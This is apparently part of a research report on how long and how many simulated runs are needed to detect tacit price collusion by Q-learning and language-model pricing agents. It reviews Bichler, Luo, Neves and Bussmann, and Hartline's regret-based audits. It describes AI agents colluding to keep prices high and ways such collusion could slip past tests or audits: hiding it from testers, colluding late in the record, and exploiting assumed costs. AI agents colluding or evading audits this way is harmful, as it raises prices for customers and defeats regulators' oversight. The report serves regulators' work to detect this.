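A 50-round test would catch only 23 percent of the runs that go on to collude. A 300-round test would catch 79 percent, and catching 95 percent would take 584 rounds.

The true share at round 50 is probably lower, because agents spend their first rounds trying out prices. If no pair could collude in the first 30 rounds and the mean stayed at 195 rounds, the share at round 50 would be 11 percent. The share also depends on what counts as collusion. The stopping rule of Keppo and colleagues takes at least 100 rounds to satisfy, so a 50-round test using that rule could never find collusion. Subtracting those 100 rounds lowers the mean to 95, which gives a share of 41 percent at round 50.

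To choose a run length, the tester therefore needs to know how the times to collusion are spread, not just their average. Measuring that spread takes pilot runs much longer than the planned test. Counting rounds can also be misleading, because a 50-round test covers only one or two decisions by the summary agents of Bichler and colleagues.

### How many runs

If a tester sees no collusion in ten runs, the true share of runs that would collude within the test could still be as high as about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If that share is p, the chance of seeing no collusion in ten runs is (1 − p)^10, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 26 percent.

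| Runs, all without collusion | Highest rate still possible at 95 percent confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95 percent |
| 5 | 45 percent |
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 21 | 13 percent |
| 59 | 5 percent |
| 299 | 1 percent |

Most of the language-model experiments in the earlier sections made between 5 and 21 runs per condition.

These limits apply only to collusion that appears before the test ends. In the exponential illustration, even if every pair eventually colluded, there would be an 8 percent chance that none of ten 50-round runs showed collusion. That is above the usual 5 percent standard, so ten runs without collusion can't rule out that every pair would eventually collude.

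A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between more runs and longer ones. The next table continues the illustration with a budget of 500 rounds and shows the chance of seeing collusion at least once. The pairs that collude take 195 rounds on average to do so.

| Design | Collusion can start in any round | No collusion in the first 30 rounds | No collusion in the first 30 rounds, and half of pairs never collude |
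| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 runs of 50 rounds | 92 percent | 70 percent | 44 percent |
| 5 runs of 100 rounds | 92 percent | 88 percent | 61 percent |
| 2 runs of 250 rounds | 92 percent | 93 percent | 60 percent |
| 1 run of 500 rounds | 92 percent | 94 percent | 47 percent |

If collusion is equally likely to start in any round, only the total number of rounds matters. If agents first go through an exploratory phase, short runs waste much of the budget on rounds in which collusion cannot start. If some pairs never collude, a single long run can miss collusion because the tester may have picked one of those pairs.

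### High prices that haven't finished falling

Longer runs also guard against mistaking slow learning for collusion. Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard learning algorithms with each other and with themselves in a market for identical products, running each pairing ten times for ten million periods. Prices settled in the competitive range within 10,000 periods when both sellers' algorithms could calculate what every price would have earned, but took a median of 600,000 periods when neither could. At one price every 15 minutes, that is 17 years. A tester who stopped those slower pairs at 100,000 periods would often record prices that were still falling.

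After ten million periods, prices were in the competitive range in 20 of the 21 pairings without the UCB algorithm, but in only 5 of the 7 with it. Two UCB learners kept their prices close to the highest that customers would pay. It is unknown whether their prices would still be that high after a hundred million periods.

Comparing prices at several checkpoints is the easiest way to guard against both mistakes, since it requires no additional runs. The tester should choose the checkpoints in advance and report all of them. If a tester checks five times and stops at the first sign of collusion, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each check, they would wrongly flag up to 23 percent of competitive markets.

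### Alternatives to waiting

A tester can avoid waiting for collusion to develop by giving agents a history at the start, as Luo and colleagues did in their 50-round tests of language models. Starting from a record of high prices shows whether agents keep prices high, not whether they would have reached those prices themselves. Even for this purpose, 50 rounds is short, because one run in which high prices survive all 50 is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with high prices that last only 17 rounds on average.

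Pretrained Q-learning programs need longer tests. Luo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which collusion faded after the programs changed partners and returned after roughly 40,000 rounds, or about 14 months if the programs set a price every 15 minutes. The longest test Luo and colleagues ran was 10,000 rounds, which would have ended well before collusion returned.

They also probed language models directly. With four available prices, there are 16 possible pairs of last-round prices. They asked each model for a price 16 times for each pair, which takes 256 requests, and calculated the most profitable response to the resulting strategy. This shows roughly what an agent would do now, including in situations a normal run might never reach. If an agent reacts a certain way only 10 percent of the time in a given situation, 16 requests would still miss that reaction in almost one case out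 of five.

Simulations run faster if a simple program stands in for the language model. Bichler and colleagues wrote one to explain how their summary agents behave. It keeps most of its previous price probabilities, shifts weight towards prices that have recently been profitable, and tries only a few higher ones. Such a program could run for millions of periods with very little computing. But it was built to imitate agents whose prices drift down, so it would be poor at finding agents that push prices up.

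The experimenter can also force a price cut during a run by copying the agents at a checkpoint and making the cut only in the copy, so the original run continues undisturbed. The table compares these designs for two language-model agents that each set a price every round.

| Design | Requests to the model | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten runs of 50 rounds | 1,000 | Collusion that takes longer to form |
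| Ten runs of 3,000 rounds | 60,000 | Pairings that rarely collude |
| Several checkpoints in one run | None beyond the run itself | Whether punishment keeps the price high |
| Ten runs of 50 rounds from a saved history of high prices | 1,000, plus the cost of the history | Whether the agents would reach high prices unaided |
| Probing every pair of four prices | 256 per agent | Reactions that build up over several rounds |
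| Ten forced cuts at each of five checkpoints, followed for eight rounds | 800 | Punishments learned after the last checkpoint |
| A simple program in place of the model | Enough to build and check it | Anything the program doesn't imitate |

Whatever the evaluation's design, its result applies to the model version tested. Luo and colleagues could not rerun Fish and colleagues' experiment with the original models, which were no longer available, and the newer models they used instead priced more competitively.

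### A competition authority's simulations

Carlos Neves and Tanise Bussmann of CADE, Brazil's competition authority, propose in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* that antitrust agencies simulate markets with language models to find the conditions in which pricing agents collude. Their simulation has two sellers in a simple market where the competitive price is $6 and the monopoly price is $8. The agents see the last 20 rounds and review their strategies every 20 rounds.

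Each run lasted 400 rounds and cost about $0.18 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and $1.51 with Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model. Nearly 99 percent of the billed text was input, since each agent's answer was little more than a price. At the same cost per round, 4,000 rounds with Gemini would cost about $1.80, so cost was hardly a reason to stop at 400. A model that wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each price would cost about four times as much per round.

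Their results show how much the necessary run length varies with the setting. When an English prompt encouraged Gemini agents to explore, both agents charged less than the competitive price for about 45 early rounds, then moved to a median of $7.30 from round 50 onwards. A 45-round test would have found unusually fierce competition. Neves and Bussmann report that prices took about 150 rounds to rise above the competitive level when the agents could talk to each other, although collusion through communication is not tacit.

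Their evidence for collusion is weaker than they suggest. They present one representative run per setting, so readers can't tell how often each result occurs. They conclude that supracompetitive prices emerged in every scenario, but the two Gemini agents that talked in Portuguese had median prices of $4.95 and $5.44. Both medians would have been above $6 if prices had stayed above $6 from round 150 to round 400. All three pairs that could talk also earned less on average than the competitive profit of $3,200 per round.

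### Auditing the prices a firm has charged

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, doubt that an agency could screen out collusive pricing programs by announcing a fixed set of simulated test cases and banning any program that fails them. A pricing program has too many possible inputs to test them all, and the ones it receives in the market may differ from the simulated ones. A firm could also hide collusion from the tester, as Volkswagen did with its emissions. The paper proposes that regulators audit data recorded while the program is in use, and require every seller to keep passing these audits.

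The audit measures how much better the seller could have done given what its rivals charged:

1. Group the rounds by the price the seller charged.
2. For each group, find the single price that would have earned the most in those rounds, with the rivals' prices unchanged.
3. Add up the extra profit from all the groups and divide by the total number of rounds.

The result is the seller's calibrated regret. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, two sellers that always charge 1.78 each have a regret of about 0.031 per round, because each could have earned that much more by charging 1.62. Sellers at the competitive price have a regret of zero. The audit doesn't test whether sellers would punish a price cut, so it doesn't distinguish tacit from seeming collusion.

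Grouping the rounds matters because comparing the seller's profit with that of one fixed price is a weaker test. Hartline and colleagues give the example of a seller that can recognise customers unwilling to pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned more than this mix, so the seller passes the weaker test. But the grouped comparison shows that it would have earned more by charging 0.60 instead of 0.66.

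The auditor can't see how much the seller would have sold at other prices, so the seller has to charge each price at random some of the time and record the probabilities. If it charged a price with a probability of 1 percent, the auditor multiplies the sales in that round by 100. This is right on average but very noisy, so the audit needs a lot of data. A sufficient number of rounds is

T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × p_max / r)² × (1/π + 1)²,

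where k is the number of available prices, p_max the highest of them, α the accepted chance of error and π the smallest probability of any price. A seller with a regret of at most r then passes, and one with at least 2r fails, each with probability 1 − α.

In Calvano and colleagues' market, sellers choose among 15 prices, the highest being 1.97. With α at 5 percent, r has to be about 0.0155 for sellers charging 1.78 to fail the test. If a seller prices at random in 15 percent of rounds, so that every price has at least a 1 percent chance, the formula requires about 675 billion rounds. Even a seller that always priced at random would need 17 billion rounds.

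The formula gives a number of rounds that is certainly enough, though fewer might do. But the audit also adds an error margin, based on the same calculation, to the seller's estimated regret. After a million rounds the margin in this example would be 12.7, while a seller earns about 0.3 per round, so an audit that short would fail every seller, competitive or not. A short simulation makes the opposite mistake and clears agents that haven't yet colluded.

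Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, acknowledge that the audit needs a lot of data and consider it better suited to online markets with very frequent sales. Their version no longer requires a seller to try every price. For an untried price, the auditor assumes the highest sales that the data allow, which are the sales at the nearest lower price the seller tried, or the whole market if it tried no lower price. Even a seller that competes would have to try other prices to pass, because if it always charged the competitive price, the auditor would assume that every customer would have bought at a slightly lower one.

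### Collusion that would pass the audit

The auditor knows only a range for the seller's cost, and the seller passes if its prices make sense for any cost in that range. In the 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learning programs without memory for a million rounds, 100 times. One had a cost of 0.1 and the other 0.2. The programs mostly settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. At its true cost, the first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012, twice the example threshold of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.3 it was only 0.003, so a regulator who thought that cost possible would have cleared the seller. (This comparison leaves out the error margin, which would have failed the seller at any cost.)

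The same thing can happen in Calvano and colleagues' market. Competition would lead both sellers to charge 1.78 if each unit cost 1.35 instead of 1, so an auditor who can't rule out a cost of 1.35 can't object to that price. Hartline and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry, or require pricing software to record the cost it was given.

A seller can also pass by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less. The audit covers only what happened in one run, not the program that produced it. If a program flips a coin at the start to decide whether to collude, and the coin lands on competition, the seller passes even if the auditor has evidence of the coin flip. Hartline and colleagues argue that nobody could judge the program itself from market data alone.

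Late collusion is harder to find because the audit averages regret over the whole record. Suppose a seller competes for 90 percent of the rounds and then charges 1.78 alongside its rival for the last 10 percent. Its regret is 0.031 in those last rounds but only 0.003 over the whole record, far below the allowed 0.0155. Auditing each period separately would avoid this, but with a tenth of the data, the error margin would be about three times as large.
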